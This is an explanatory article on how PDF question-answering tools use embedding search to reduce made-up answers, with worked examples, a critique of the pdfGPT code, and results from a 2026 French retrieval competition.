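# Asking a language model questions about one PDF, and how far embedding search limits made-up answers

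## From an uploaded PDF to an answer

A PDF question-answering tool answers questions in ordinary language about a document the user uploads, often with page numbers. It searches the document for the passages most relevant to the question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Makers of these tools often say the search helps prevent made-up answers. How well it can do so depends on what the language model does with the passages.

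### Why a language model writes falsehoods

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next token given the text so far, then adds one of the more likely ones. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. This process doesn't include looking up facts, and a sentence with the wrong date can be as fluent as one with the right date.

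In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the birthday is in autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its explanation with facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn the regularities of spelling from many examples. Birthdays have no such regularities, so if one occurs only once in the training text (in an obituary, say), the model has very little to go on. The paper proves a lower bound for models that have been through only the first stage of training and whose probabilities match the training text well: if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to make errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The paper also points out that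 errors are not inevitable, because a program could answer a fixed list of questions correctly and write "I don't know" to everything else.

Later training could in principle teach a model to hold back in that way, but the usual tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average and admitting ignorance scores nothing, so developers who tune a model for high scores also tune it to guess. Supplying a document does not remove this incentive, because a guess still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails to find the answer. This argument concerns only incentives, and measurement is needed to show how often models invent answers about a document they have been given.

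### Tokens and the context window

OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Other languages often need more tokens to say the same thing. In a University of New Mexico lesson, GPT-4's tokenizer splits a request for a train ticket to Tokyo into 13 tokens in English and 19 in French, partly because the French word *voudrais* takes three tokens.

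A PDF tool can send a model only as much text as fits in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The window must also hold the instructions and the question. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the standard version of gpt-3.5-turbo, then the company's most popular chat model, had a window of about 4,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, assumes about 800 tokens to a page, so the window held about five pages. At that rate, a 40-page lease would run to 32,000 tokens, eight times the limit. Even the enlarged version that OpenAI announced in June 2023 held only about 20 pages. The builders of early tools such as pdfGPT had to select parts of a document that long because they could not send all of it to the model.

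The limit has since risen. Later in 2023 OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which could take more than 300 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, or roughly 1,150 pages, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of one million tokens. The remaining constraint is cost. GPT-6 Astra's basic price is 10 dollars per million input tokens, so sending the whole lease costs 32 cents per question, before any discount for repeated text. Sending five 100-word passages instead costs less than one cent in total.

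### The steps in order

Suppose a tenant uploads that lease and asks how much notice to give before moving out.

The tool first extracts the text. A PDF mainly records where characters go on the page, not their reading order, so the extraction program has to reconstruct the lines and can run two columns together or scramble a table. If a scanned page contains only an image, the tool needs character recognition to read it. Later steps cannot use text that is lost during extraction.

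Next the tool cuts the text into passages, also called chunks. At 100 words each, the lease yields about 240 of them. A short passage keeps to one subject but may lose the context a reader needs to interpret it, while a long one includes irrelevant text and takes up more of the context window. Cutting at a fixed length can also separate related sentences. If one passage ends with "the tenant must give two months' notice" and the next begins with "unless the landlord agrees otherwise", a search that finds only the first passage returns the rule without its exception. Many tools therefore let neighbouring passages overlap by a sentence or two.

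The tool then computes an embedding of each passage. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. A separate model produces the embeddings. The two embedding models that OpenAI's guide recommends return lists of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers unless the developer asks for fewer. People cannot interpret the individual numbers, and the tool uses only the distances between lists. Since the passages do not change, the tool can compute their embeddings once and store them. With the smaller of the two models, embedding about 62,500 pages costs a dollar.

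When the question arrives, the tool embeds it with the same model and looks for the passages whose embeddings lie closest. The usual measure of closeness, and the one OpenAI recommends, is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers when one treats them as arrows from a common origin. For a question $q$ and a passage $p$,

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

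The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in that arrow's list. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is 1 when the arrows point the same way.

With lists of three numbers, the calculation can be done by hand. Let the tenant's question be (1,1,0). Let passage A, the clause on ending the tenancy, be (2,1,0), and passage B, a clause on servicing the boiler, be (0,1,2). The question has length √2 and each passage has length √5, so the denominator is √10 for both passages.

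- For A the top is 1×2 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 3, and 3/√10 is about 0.95.
- For B the top is 1×0 + 1×1 + 0×2 = 1, and 1/√10 is about 0.32.

The search takes A. Doubling every number in A would leave its score at 0.95, because only the direction of the arrow counts. (OpenAI's embeddings all have length 1, so for them the bottom of the fraction drops out and the multiplication alone gives the score.)

A high score means that two texts are related, but one may not answer the other. A clause about the notice a landlord must give before an inspection may well score close to A, because it also concerns notice. The search also ranks some clause first even when none is relevant, so if the lease contained no clause on ending the tenancy, the model would receive the boiler clause, with its score of 0.32, unless the developer had set a minimum score.

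Once the tool has the closest passages, usually several, it builds the prompt, which is the full text sent to the language model. A simple example in OpenAI's guide contains a Wikipedia article on curling, a question about who won the gold medal at the 2022 Winter Olympics, and the instruction "If the answer cannot be found, write 'I don't know.'" A PDF tool uses the selected passages in place of the article. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, as it generates any other text. The instruction can make "I don't know" a more probable reply, but it is only part of the prompt and can't stop the model from making up an answer.

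Lewis, Perez and colleagues named this combination of searching and writing in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), and the name is usually shortened to RAG. Their system searched 21 million hundred-word passages from Wikipedia. They trained part of the search together with the model that wrote the answers, which today's PDF tools don't do.

### What the search changes, and what it leaves alone

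One can write the last step, the generation of the answer, as a probability:

$$p_\theta(y_i \mid q, z, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here $y_i$ is the next token of the answer, $q$ is the question, $z$ is the text the tool has supplied, the remaining $y$'s are the tokens already written, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. An answer therefore depends on both the supplied text and the weights. Searching a PDF changes $z$ but not $\theta$, so the model can still use what it learned in training, its training memory, whatever document the user uploads.

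Lewis and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the supplied passages and how much on the model's weights. They listed 82 positions, such as President of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. They did this once with passages from the 2016 Wikipedia and once with passages from the 2018 edition, without changing the weights. With the 2016 passages, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 passages, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the passages and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% for one mismatched pairing and 4% for the other. For questions of this kind, the supplied text largely determined the answer.

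The retrieved passages did not fully determine the system's answers. On Natural Questions, a standard test set, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Clues in the passages may have helped with some of these, but a system that could only copy answers from the passages would have scored zero.

Another of their examples shows the writing model using both text and weights within a single sentence. It was asked to write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, and one of the passages it received mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*. That passage strongly influenced the word "Sun" but had little effect on the rest of the title. When the researchers gave the model the words "The Sun" without any passages, it still completed the title, so the passage had pointed it towards the novel and its weights had supplied most of the name. The model had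 400 million weights, tiny by present standards, so one should not apply the percentages to current tools. But any model that writes its answer from a prompt depends on both the text and its weights.

Having the right text in the window doesn't guarantee that the model will use it correctly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The word was in the question, so the error came from how the model processed it, and search could not have fixed it. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its working before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

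Whether an answer drawn from training memory counts as an error depends on how hallucination is defined, and definitions in the literature differ. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, though they note that the word is also commonly used for text not grounded in the training data or the prompt. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, sets out a framework with no notion of truth. Under it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. For someone asking questions about a PDF, the natural standard is the PDF, so a hallucination is any statement in the answer that the document does not support, even if the statement is true.

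Suppose a short lease of an English flat contains nothing about inspections, and the tool answers that the landlord must give 24 hours' written notice before inspecting the state of repair. English law does require this, but the answer is still a hallucination because the lease doesn't support it. Now suppose the lease names a Mrs Okafor as landlord, and she sold the flat last year. The answer "Mrs Okafor is the landlord" is false, but it is not a hallucination, because the lease supports it. A better search of the same PDF would find her name more reliably but would not correct the answer.

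## pdfGPT: a 2023 tool that promised fewer hallucinations through better embeddings

Bhaskar Tripathi's *pdfGPT* (2023) is a free program for asking questions about a PDF, and its selling point was better search. Tripathi wrote in the README, the introductory page for the program's code, that ChatPDF and other services were "prone to hallucination problem" and that improved embeddings were a good way to avoid it. The project became popular, with 7,171 stars (bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub) in April 2026, according to SourcePulse.

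Tripathi's claims grew stronger over time. A later variant, PDF GPT Turbo, was described as giving a "hallucination free response" because its embeddings were better than OpenAI's. That description is preserved in a copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and small programs. In December 2024 Tripathi added to the README that pdfGPT was "still the most accurate application" of its kind. The README contains no test results for these claims, so the code is the best evidence of what the tool could do.

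Tripathi blamed "poor embeddings" for the chatty and irrelevant replies that OpenAI's models sometimes gave, which confuses two kinds of model. OpenAI's embedding models are separate from the language models that write its answers, and someone who pastes text straight into a language model runs no embedding search. pdfGPT replaces the embeddings used for the search but still uses an OpenAI model to write the answers. If it hallucinates less than its rivals, it must be because it finds better passages.

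ChatPDF, the best known of those rivals, worked in much the same way. According to a guide by Jeff Muday of Wake Forest University, it built a "semantic index" of all of a document's paragraphs and could view only a few paragraphs related to the question at once. It used GPT-3.5, could not read scanned pages and sometimes confused the rows and columns of tables. ChatPDF now describes its index as a "comprehensive map" of the document's content and meaning, and clicking a citation scrolls the PDF to the source. Tripathi doesn't say which embeddings ChatPDF used, so the README contains no evidence that they were worse.

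### From pages to passages

Tripathi edited the program behind the public demo many times in 2023, according to the change log of *pdfChatter* (2023), and was still changing it in 2025. Users' copies of the 2023 program remain on Hugging Face, and they all split and search a document in the same way. The current demo may work differently.

The program reads the text of each page, replaces line breaks with spaces and treats anything between two spaces as a word. It then splits the page into non-overlapping passages of 150 words and puts a page number in front of each.

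Few pages divide evenly into 150-word passages, so the program moves any leftover words to the start of the next page before splitting that page. This avoids very short passages and can keep together a sentence that runs over the page break. But the program labels each passage only with the number of the page where it ends, even if it began on the page before.

For example, in a report with 400 words on every page, words 1–150 and 151–300 of page 1 become two passages labelled page 1. The last 100 words move to page 2, which now has 500. The first passage labelled page 2 therefore has 100 words from page 1 and only 50 from page 2. The last 50 words of page 2 then move to page 3, which now has 450. These fill exactly three passages, so no words move to page 4.

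| Page | Words to cut, including those moved | Passages with this page's label | Words moved to the next page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 500 | 3 | 50 |
| 3 | 450 | 3 | 0 |

One in four passages straddles a page break, and one in eight words carries the wrong page number. Suppose the report states its budget in the last line of page 1 and a user asks for it. If the search finds the right passage and the model correctly copies the figure and the passage's page number, the answer cites page 2. The user doesn't find the figure there and may well conclude that the model made it up. Better embeddings can't fix this, because the program assigns page numbers before it computes any embeddings.

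The problem is worse in documents with little text on each page. If each slide in a lecture has 50 words, the program moves the text of slide 1 to slide 2, then moves all 100 words to slide 3, where it has enough for a passage. That passage contains all three slides but is labeled 3. The next is labeled 6, and so on, so even a correctly copied label can't direct the reader to slide 1 or 2.

pdfGPT also numbers pages from the start of the file. If a report has twelve pages of front matter in roman numerals, the page printed as 1 is page 13 of the file. A user who goes by the printed numbers will look in the wrong place even when pdfGPT's page label is right.

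### Finding the five nearest passages

The program turns each passage into an embedding with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that returns a list of 512 numbers for any piece of text. Spark NLP's *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2020) describes it as suited to sentences, phrases and short paragraphs. The version in pdfGPT is a deep averaging network, which averages the embeddings of single words and pairs of neighbouring words, then passes the result through a few layers of calculation.

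Averaging is fast, but it discards most of the word order. "The landlord must notify the tenant" and "The tenant must notify the landlord" contain the same words and share four of their five pairs of neighbouring words. Their averages are therefore very close, though the sentences impose the duty on different people.

Length is also a problem, because a paragraph's embedding becomes more "diluted" as the paragraph gets longer, according to the guide to the encoder from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning project. A 15-word sentence that holds the answer makes up only a tenth of a 150-word passage, and the rest may be about something else.

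One part of the encoder's training suits question answering. *Universal Sentence Encoder Visually Explained* describes how the encoder learned to match texts with their replies, using pages from question-and-answer sites and discussion forums. During this training, the reply's embedding went through an additional network before the comparison. pdfGPT skips this step and compares the question's embedding directly with those of the passages.

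For the comparison it uses Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, instead of cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1 the choice makes no difference to the ranking. Multiplying out the squared distance between a question $q$ and a passage $p$ gives

$$\lVert q-p\rVert^2=\lVert q\rVert^2+\lVert p\rVert^2-2\,q\cdot p$$

If both lengths are 1, the first two terms add up to 2 and the product $q\cdot p$ is the cosine, so

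$$\lVert q-p\rVert^2=2-2\cos(q,p)$$

The distance shrinks as the cosine grows, so the nearest passage is always the one with the highest cosine. In the lease example, the clause on ending the tenancy had a cosine of 0.95 with the tenant's question, and the boiler clause had 0.32. With the vectors scaled to length 1, the tenancy clause is at a distance of 0.32 from the question and the boiler clause is at 1.17, so the tenancy clause still comes first.

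Without the scaling, distance and cosine can rank clauses differently. The boiler clause, (0,1,2), is 2.24 away from the question, (1,1,0). Doubling the tenancy clause to (4,2,0) leaves its cosine with the question at 0.95 but puts it 3.16 away, so a search by distance would return the boiler clause. TensorFlow's guide describes the encoder's embeddings as "approximately normalized", meaning their lengths are close to 1, so pdfGPT's ranking should be almost the same as a ranking by cosine.

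The program gives the model only the five passages nearest to the question. A 60-page report with 400 words to a page has 24,000 words, which the program cuts into 160 passages. The model therefore writes its answer with 750 words of the report, or about 3%.

Tripathi justifies the nearest-neighbour method by citing a post from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but Karpathy has recommended a different method, which *Why does Andrej Karpathy Use SVMs for Embedding Lookups?* explains. For each question, this method trains a small classifier, called a support vector machine, to distinguish the question from all the passages, then ranks the passages by the classifier's score. The nearest-neighbour method gives every number in the embedding equal weight, including those that mostly reflect stock phrases or formatting found throughout the document. The classifier learns to give those numbers less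 weight, which might well improve the ranking.

### Five passages for every question

The search in pdfGPT has no cut-off for how distant a passage can be from the question. If someone uploads a report on a city's water supply and asks who won the 1998 football World Cup, the program still sends the model the five passages nearest to the question. The search returns these passages without their distances, so no later step of the program can distinguish a close match from a poor one.

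pdfGPT can't read scanned documents because it has no character recognition, which Tripathi lists among the planned features. Each scanned page yields an empty text, which the program carries forward until the last page, where it has to produce a passage. The search index for a 60-page scan is therefore a single passage labelled page 60, with nothing between its quotation marks. The search returns this passage for every question because there is no other.

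A cut-off would be easy to add. The program could drop every passage more than 1 away from the question, for example, which corresponds to a cosine below 0.5. That would probably deal with the World Cup question. It would help less with a question about the city's spending on leaks in 2019 if the report gives figures only for 2018 and 2020, because the passages with those figures would be very close to the question. A stricter cut-off would remove more irrelevant passages, but also more of those that answer the question in unfamiliar words. pdfGPT has no cut-off and leaves the language model to decide whether the passages answer the question.

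### "Found Nothing"

The prompt begins with the five passages and their labels, followed by instructions to write a reply that is both comprehensive and short, based on the search results, with a page number in square brackets at the end of each sentence. The main safeguard against hallucination is the instruction "Only include information found in the results and don't add any additional information." Another instruction is to make sure that the answer is correct, but the model can check it only against the same five passages and its training memory.

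For questions that the document doesn't answer, the prompt has this rule: "If the text does not relate to the query, simply state 'Found Nothing'." But text can relate to a question without answering it. The passages with the leak spending for 2018 and 2020, for example, relate to a question about 2019. A model that followed the rule literally would have no reason to write "Found Nothing", and the prompt has no instruction for what to write instead. OpenAI's guide covers this case with its instruction to write "I don't know" if the answer cannot be found.

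Even when the rule applies, the model may not follow it. The program does not compare the answer with the passages afterwards or check that any page the model cites is among the five results.

Chance plays a part as well. The 2023 program sends the prompt to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, with the temperature set to 0.7. Temperature controls how strongly the choice of the next token favours the likelier candidates. At temperature $T$, the model's probabilities $p_i$ become

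$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that the first token determines whether the model replies "Found Nothing" or invents an answer, and that the model gives these openings probabilities of 70% and 30% before temperature is applied. At a temperature of 0.7, a user who asked the same question repeatedly would get an invented answer about 23% of the time. At 0.3, the share would fall to 6%.

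PDF GPT Turbo was advertised as giving "hallucination free" answers, and it does use a temperature of 0.3 for gpt-3.5-turbo. But its prompt for that model drops the "Found Nothing" rule and the instruction to include only information found in the results, the two instructions most directly aimed at hallucination. The prompt still tells the model to answer from the search results, cite page numbers, keep to the question and be brief. The search method is unchanged.

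When users select GPT-4, the Turbo code instead sends their questions to text-davinci-003, an older model, with the longer prompt that includes the safeguards. One user's edited copy on Hugging Face appears to send the model the question without any passages, yet its description still credits the embeddings with "hallucination free" answers.

Tripathi doesn't explain why the rule disappeared from the Turbo prompt. Complaints about it may have been one reason. In Hugging Face's *Improve output quality* thread, a user reported that pdfGPT often replied "found nothing" to general questions such as "what is the file about?" The user suspected both the prompt and the search, probably rightly. No passage in a report on water supply, for example, resembles that question, so the search returns five more or less arbitrary passages, and a model that follows the rule may reasonably reply that it found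 nothing.

Users of BookGPT, a tool with the same prompt, ran into this too. In the thread *'Found Nothing'*, harleysmart reported trying a few PDFs and getting an answer only once, an accurate summary of a 13-page document. Someone replied that BookGPT is meant for finding specific information and may not suit summaries. These anecdotes show that the rule can suppress answers the document contains, but not how often this happened. Removing the rule lets the model answer general questions again, but also removes the only instruction to admit that an answer is missing.

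The problem matters for Turbo because many of its twelve ready-made questions are general, such as requests for a summary of the paper, its main findings or its limitations. To summarize a 60-page report, the model would have to rely on five passages chosen because they resembled the wording of the request.

### Which errors better embeddings prevent

Tripathi's claim is correct for one common kind of error, in which the search misses the passage that contains the answer. Suppose the water report gives the number of burst pipes in a single passage, and a poor embedding ranks that passage ninth for the question "How often did the mains fail?" because the two share few words. The model receives five other passages about the mains and may take a number from one of them or from its training memory. If a better embedding ranks the passage second, the model receives the right number and is much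 less likely to invent one. Hybrid search, which also searches for the question's own words, can help in the same way when the question contains a name or a part number.

The README gives an example of a specific question that a single passage can answer. Asked about the cap on room rent in an Indian health insurance policy, pdfGPT answered that it was 5,000 rupees a day and cited page 1.

A little arithmetic shows how far this improvement can go. Let $a$ be the share of a user's questions that the document answers, and $r$ the chance that the search finds the answer when there is one. The model then receives the answer for a share $ar$ of all questions. Let $e$ be the chance that it writes something unsupported when it has the answer, and $f$ the chance when it doesn't. The overall rate of hallucinated answers is

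$$H=ar\,e+(1-ar)\,f$$

Better embeddings raise $r$, but only up to 1, and they don't affect $a$. In an invented example with 100 questions, the report contains the answers to 80, and the search finds 70% of those, or 56. The model hallucinates on 5% of the 56 questions for which it has the answer and on 40% of the other 44. That gives 2.8 plus 17.6, or about 20 hallucinated answers.

With a perfect search, the model would receive the answer to all 80 questions that the report covers. It would get 4 of them wrong and make up answers to 8 of the 20 that the report doesn't cover, for a total of 12, which is a large reduction. If the search stayed as it was and the model made up answers to only 10% of the questions it lacked the answer to, the total would be about 7. With these figures, making the model decline more reliably when it lacks the answer helps more than perfecting the search. Perfecting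 the search would help more with other figures, for instance if nearly every question had an answer in the document.

Tripathi warns in the README that gpt-3.5-turbo may answer badly when the passages found are not very similar to the question, and recommends text-davinci-003 or GPT-4 for those cases. Switching the language model changes neither the embeddings nor the five passages. If the switch improves the answers, as Tripathi reports, the quality of a poorly supported answer depends heavily on how the model handles weak search results.

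Some questions also need more text than five passages can hold. If the water report makes its recommendations in twelve passages, a request to list them all can't succeed, because at least seven of the twelve never reach the model. The limit of five was partly Tripathi's choice. Five passages come to about 1,000 tokens, and a 4,000-token window had room for about fifteen, along with the instructions and an answer of up to 512 tokens. Fifteen passages could have included all twelve recommendations if the search ranked them high enough, though the model would still have received less than a tenth of the report.

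## Five search methods on French PDFs: does the search find the right page?

The README for pdfGPT gives no figure for how often its search finds the right passage, but a French competition in 2026 measured this for other systems by asking entrants to name the pages behind each answer. EvalLLM2026, a workshop on testing language models, ran the competition with organizers from a CNRS research group and AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency. *Page-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for EvalLLM 2026* (Kelious, 2026) describes five entries that use the same language model and differ only in how they search.

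The collection has 375 French documents on defence, totalling 10,741 pages, according to *ELO-GRAG@EvalLLM 2026*, a paper by another team (Ehrhart, Meli Songuon and colleagues). Half the documents have eight pages or fewer, and the longest has 1,180. A system must find the right page among all these pages, which is harder than searching one short PDF.

For each of the 595 questions, a system returns an answer and a list of pages. Kelious reports the scores without the organizers' formulas, so the definitions here are the standard ones. Top1 is the share of questions for which the first page listed is right. MRR@10 gives each question 1 point if the first right page is listed first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on down to tenth place, then averages these scores. Recall@10 is the share of the expected pages that appear among the first ten. A language model also grades the answers.

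| System | Top1 | MRR@10 | Recall@10 | Answer grade | Minutes for 595 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.291 | 0.343 | 0.299 | 0.482 | 70.3 |
| Embedding search | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.238 | 65.2 |
| The two merged | 0.165 | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.420 | 77.5 |
| Merged, with a reranker | 0.204 | 0.257 | 0.243 | 0.426 | 78.3 |
| The same, with the question split into parts | 0.359 | 0.445 | 0.401 | 0.594 | 101.1 |
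| Average of all entries in the competition | 0.379 | 0.458 | 0.463 | 0.591 | – |
| Best in the competition | 0.641 | 0.736 | 0.715 | 0.842 | – |

All five Top1 scores are multiples of 1/103, so the organizers apparently scored only 103 of the 595 questions. If so, keyword search ranked a correct page first for 30 questions, embedding search for 8, and the full system for 37. A difference of four or five questions could easily be due to chance.

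The page scores also depend on the language model, gpt-5.4-mini. It receives at most eight pages and has instructions to cite only the pages its answer needs. If the search finds the right page but the model doesn't cite it, the system gets no credit.

### Keyword search

All five systems cut long pages into passages of 220 words, each sharing 40 words with the next. No passage crosses a page break, which avoids the page-number errors that occur in pdfGPT.

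BM25, a formula from the 1990s, ranks the passages by the words they share with the question. Each word of the question that occurs in a passage adds this much to the passage's score:

$$\mathrm{IDF}\cdot\frac{f\,(k+1)}{f+k\left(1-b+b\,L/\bar L\right)}$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, $L$ is the passage's length and $\bar L$ is the average length. Developers often set the constants $k$ and $b$ to about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, a weight that is higher for rarer words. If $n$ of $N$ passages contain the word, a common version is

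$$\mathrm{IDF}=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$$

Suppose that "deposit" occurs in 3 of the 240 passages in the tenant's lease, and "tenant" in 200. Their weights are 4.23 and 0.18, so a match on "deposit" counts 23 times as much. In a passage of average length, ten occurrences of a word count less than twice as much as one. The length term stops long passages from ranking higher just because they contain more words.

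BM25 is good at finding a ship's name or a contract number, because few passages contain it. But it can't match "spectacles" to a question about glasses.

### What embedding search misses

Embedding search did far worse than BM25 on every measure on the French documents, even though it should be better at synonyms. Kelious plausibly suggests that it found pages on the right topic that didn't contain the answer, but notes that the overall scores can't confirm this.

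Most of a passage's embedding reflects its general subject. Two reports of a naval exercise, one from March 2019 and one from May 2021, may use nearly the same words and so get nearly the same embedding. A reader who asks about 2021 needs the search to tell them apart by date. Numbers cause the same problem. Rare surnames and serial numbers are even harder, because they appeared rarely or never in the embedding model's training data, so the model had little chance to learn how to represent them.

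Negation changes a sentence's meaning but not its subject. "The policy covers flood damage" and "The policy does not cover flood damage" are likely to get similar embeddings, so a search for one tends to find the other. This does no harm if both passages reach the language model, but it matters when there is room for only one, or when someone asks for everything a policy excludes. BM25 helps little, because it gives almost no weight to a word as common as "not".

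Embedding search and BM25 can both fail on tables. Suppose a table headed "Burst pipes by district" runs to 60 rows, and the tool cuts it in half. The second passage contains district names and numbers but nothing about pipes. Its embedding can't reflect a subject that isn't in the passage, and BM25 can't match the word "pipes". A developer can fix this by copying the heading into every passage cut from the table.

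The embedding score is so low that a fault in the set-up is also possible. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (Kobeissi and Langlais, 2026) reports the opposite order in a test on American company filings. Embedding search found 34% of the pages with the answer in its top five passages, while BM25 found only 7%. Keyword search can fail on questions like the one about Amcor's "net AR" at the end of "FY2020". The page has "Trade receivables, net" and "June 30, 2020", which a person who knows accounting would recognize as a match, but it shares few useful words with the question.

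### Merging the two lists

Using both methods seems sensible, since they fail on different questions. *Searching for Best Practices in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) made this combination, called hybrid search, its default after tests on two standard sets of search questions.

BM25 scores have no fixed maximum and cosines never exceed 1, so one can't simply add them. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's place in the two lists:

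$$\text{score}=\sum_{\text{lists}}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}}$$

A passage in third place on both lists scores 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317. A passage that comes first on one list and twelfth on the other scores 1/61 + 1/72 = 0.0303, so it ranks lower. Because the formula adds 60 to each rank, first place on a list contributes only 16% more to the score than eleventh place.

The rule favours passages that appear on both lists, which is a drawback when one of the lists is poor. Kelious merged up to 60 candidates from each method. A passage ranked sixtieth on both lists scores 1/120 + 1/120 = 0.0167, while a passage ranked first on one list and missing from the other scores 1/61 = 0.0164. With lists of this length, any passage on both lists ranks above any passage on only one. If BM25 puts the right page first and the embedding search doesn't return it, every passage on both lists ranks above the right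 page.

That may be why the merged search put a right page first for only 17 of the 103 questions, compared with 30 for BM25 alone. Kobeissi and Langlais used the same formula with equal weights, but in their test embeddings did better than BM25. Merging lowered the share of answer pages found from 34% for embeddings alone to 23%. In both tests, the merged search did better than the weaker method and worse than the stronger one.

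Ehrhart and colleagues did much better with a merged search on the same French documents. Their search ranked a correct page first for 49 of the 103 questions and scored 0.566 on MRR@10, well above the competition's average. They gave the BM25 list half the weight of the embedding list and took more candidates, 200 from BM25 and 120 from the embeddings. With these settings, a passage at the top of the embedding list scores 0.0164 even if BM25 misses it, while one at the bottom of both lists scores only 0.0075, so a strong result from one method can still rank well after merging.

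Their system also used a different embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and rebuilt tables when it extracted the text. Its passages could be up to 900 words long, so nearly every page stayed in one piece and most tables would have kept their headings. It submitted every page the search selected, without letting the language model drop any. No experiment tested these differences separately, and the scores date from before the organizers' final review. The comparison does show that readers can tell little about how well a search works from the label "hybrid search" on a product page.

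### Reranking and splitting the question

Unlike an embedding search, a reranker processes the question and a passage together and scores the pair, so it can use details such as the year in the question, which the passage's embedding may barely reflect. Running it on every passage in a large collection would take too long, so a tool uses it only on the best candidates from a faster search.

In Kelious's system, the reranker reordered 25 candidates. It improved all the page scores and added less than a minute to the whole run, or about 0.08 seconds per question. On Top1 the gain was only four questions, and the system still did worse than BM25 alone. The reranker couldn't recover any right pages that the merging had pushed below the top 25. Kobeissi and Langlais applied a reranker to the results of their embedding search rather than to a merged list, and it raised the share of answer pages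 found from 34% to 41%.

Splitting the question improved the results most. A system that does this would answer "Which shipyard built the frigate, and when did it enter service?" by searching for the shipyard and the date separately. The two facts might be on different pages, and a single search for the whole question might find neither. With this step added, the system got its best result on every measure and put a right page first for 37 questions, up from 21.

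Splitting added about 2.3 seconds per question. The full system took 10.2 seconds per question, including the answer, and BM25 alone took 7.1. With the full system, the language model declined to answer 66 times in 595, compared with 88 for BM25 and 156 for embedding search. But its answers contained more stray characters from other writing systems and more leftover chat phrases. The counts of refusals and flaws were automatic, and nobody checked them by hand.

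It isn't clear why splitting helped. Kelious has no results for individual questions, so the gain may not have come from questions with several parts. The lead over BM25, 37 questions to 30, could also be due to chance. None of the five systems adds reranking and splitting to BM25 without embeddings, and that version might have done just as well or better.

### Searching inside one document

A PDF tool already has the right document, so it only needs to find the right page. Kobeissi and Langlais measured how much this helps, using 150 questions about company filings. When they restricted the embedding search to the filing that contained the answer, the top five passages covered 60% of the pages with the answer, up from 34% when they searched every filing.

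This is the closest available estimate of how often a tool like pdfGPT finds the right text, and it may be too high. Each passage had up to 1,024 tokens, so five could hold about 3,800 words, five times as much as pdfGPT's five passages. But company filings are unusually hard to search because they are long and repeat the same wording and tables. The figure was 56% for annual reports and 89% for the short notices that companies file about single events, though only nine questions were about those notices.

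One way to improve on a plain embedding search, called HyDE, is to have a language model make up a passage that might answer the question, then search for real passages close to it. The invented figures will usually be wrong, but the passage is worded more like a filing than the question is. Across all the filings, averaging four such passages raised the share of answer pages found from 34% to 42%, and adding a reranker raised it to 46%.

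Kobeissi and Langlais improved the result to 55% by training an embedding model to pick out the right pages of filings. But they trained it mainly on annual reports. It found 62% of the answer pages in annual reports and only 10% in transcripts of earnings calls, where the best untrained method found 36%. Someone building a tool for any PDF a user might upload can't rely on this kind of training.

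Finding the right page doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When the researchers searched only the pages known to hold the answer, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, correctly answered 34% of 50 questions that required a number. When they searched the whole filing, it got 26% right. A larger model would probably do better with the same pages.

### A mathematical limit, and a test with 46 texts

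Embedding search also has a limit that training cannot remove. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that once a collection is large enough, embeddings of $d$ numbers cannot return the right results for every possible question.

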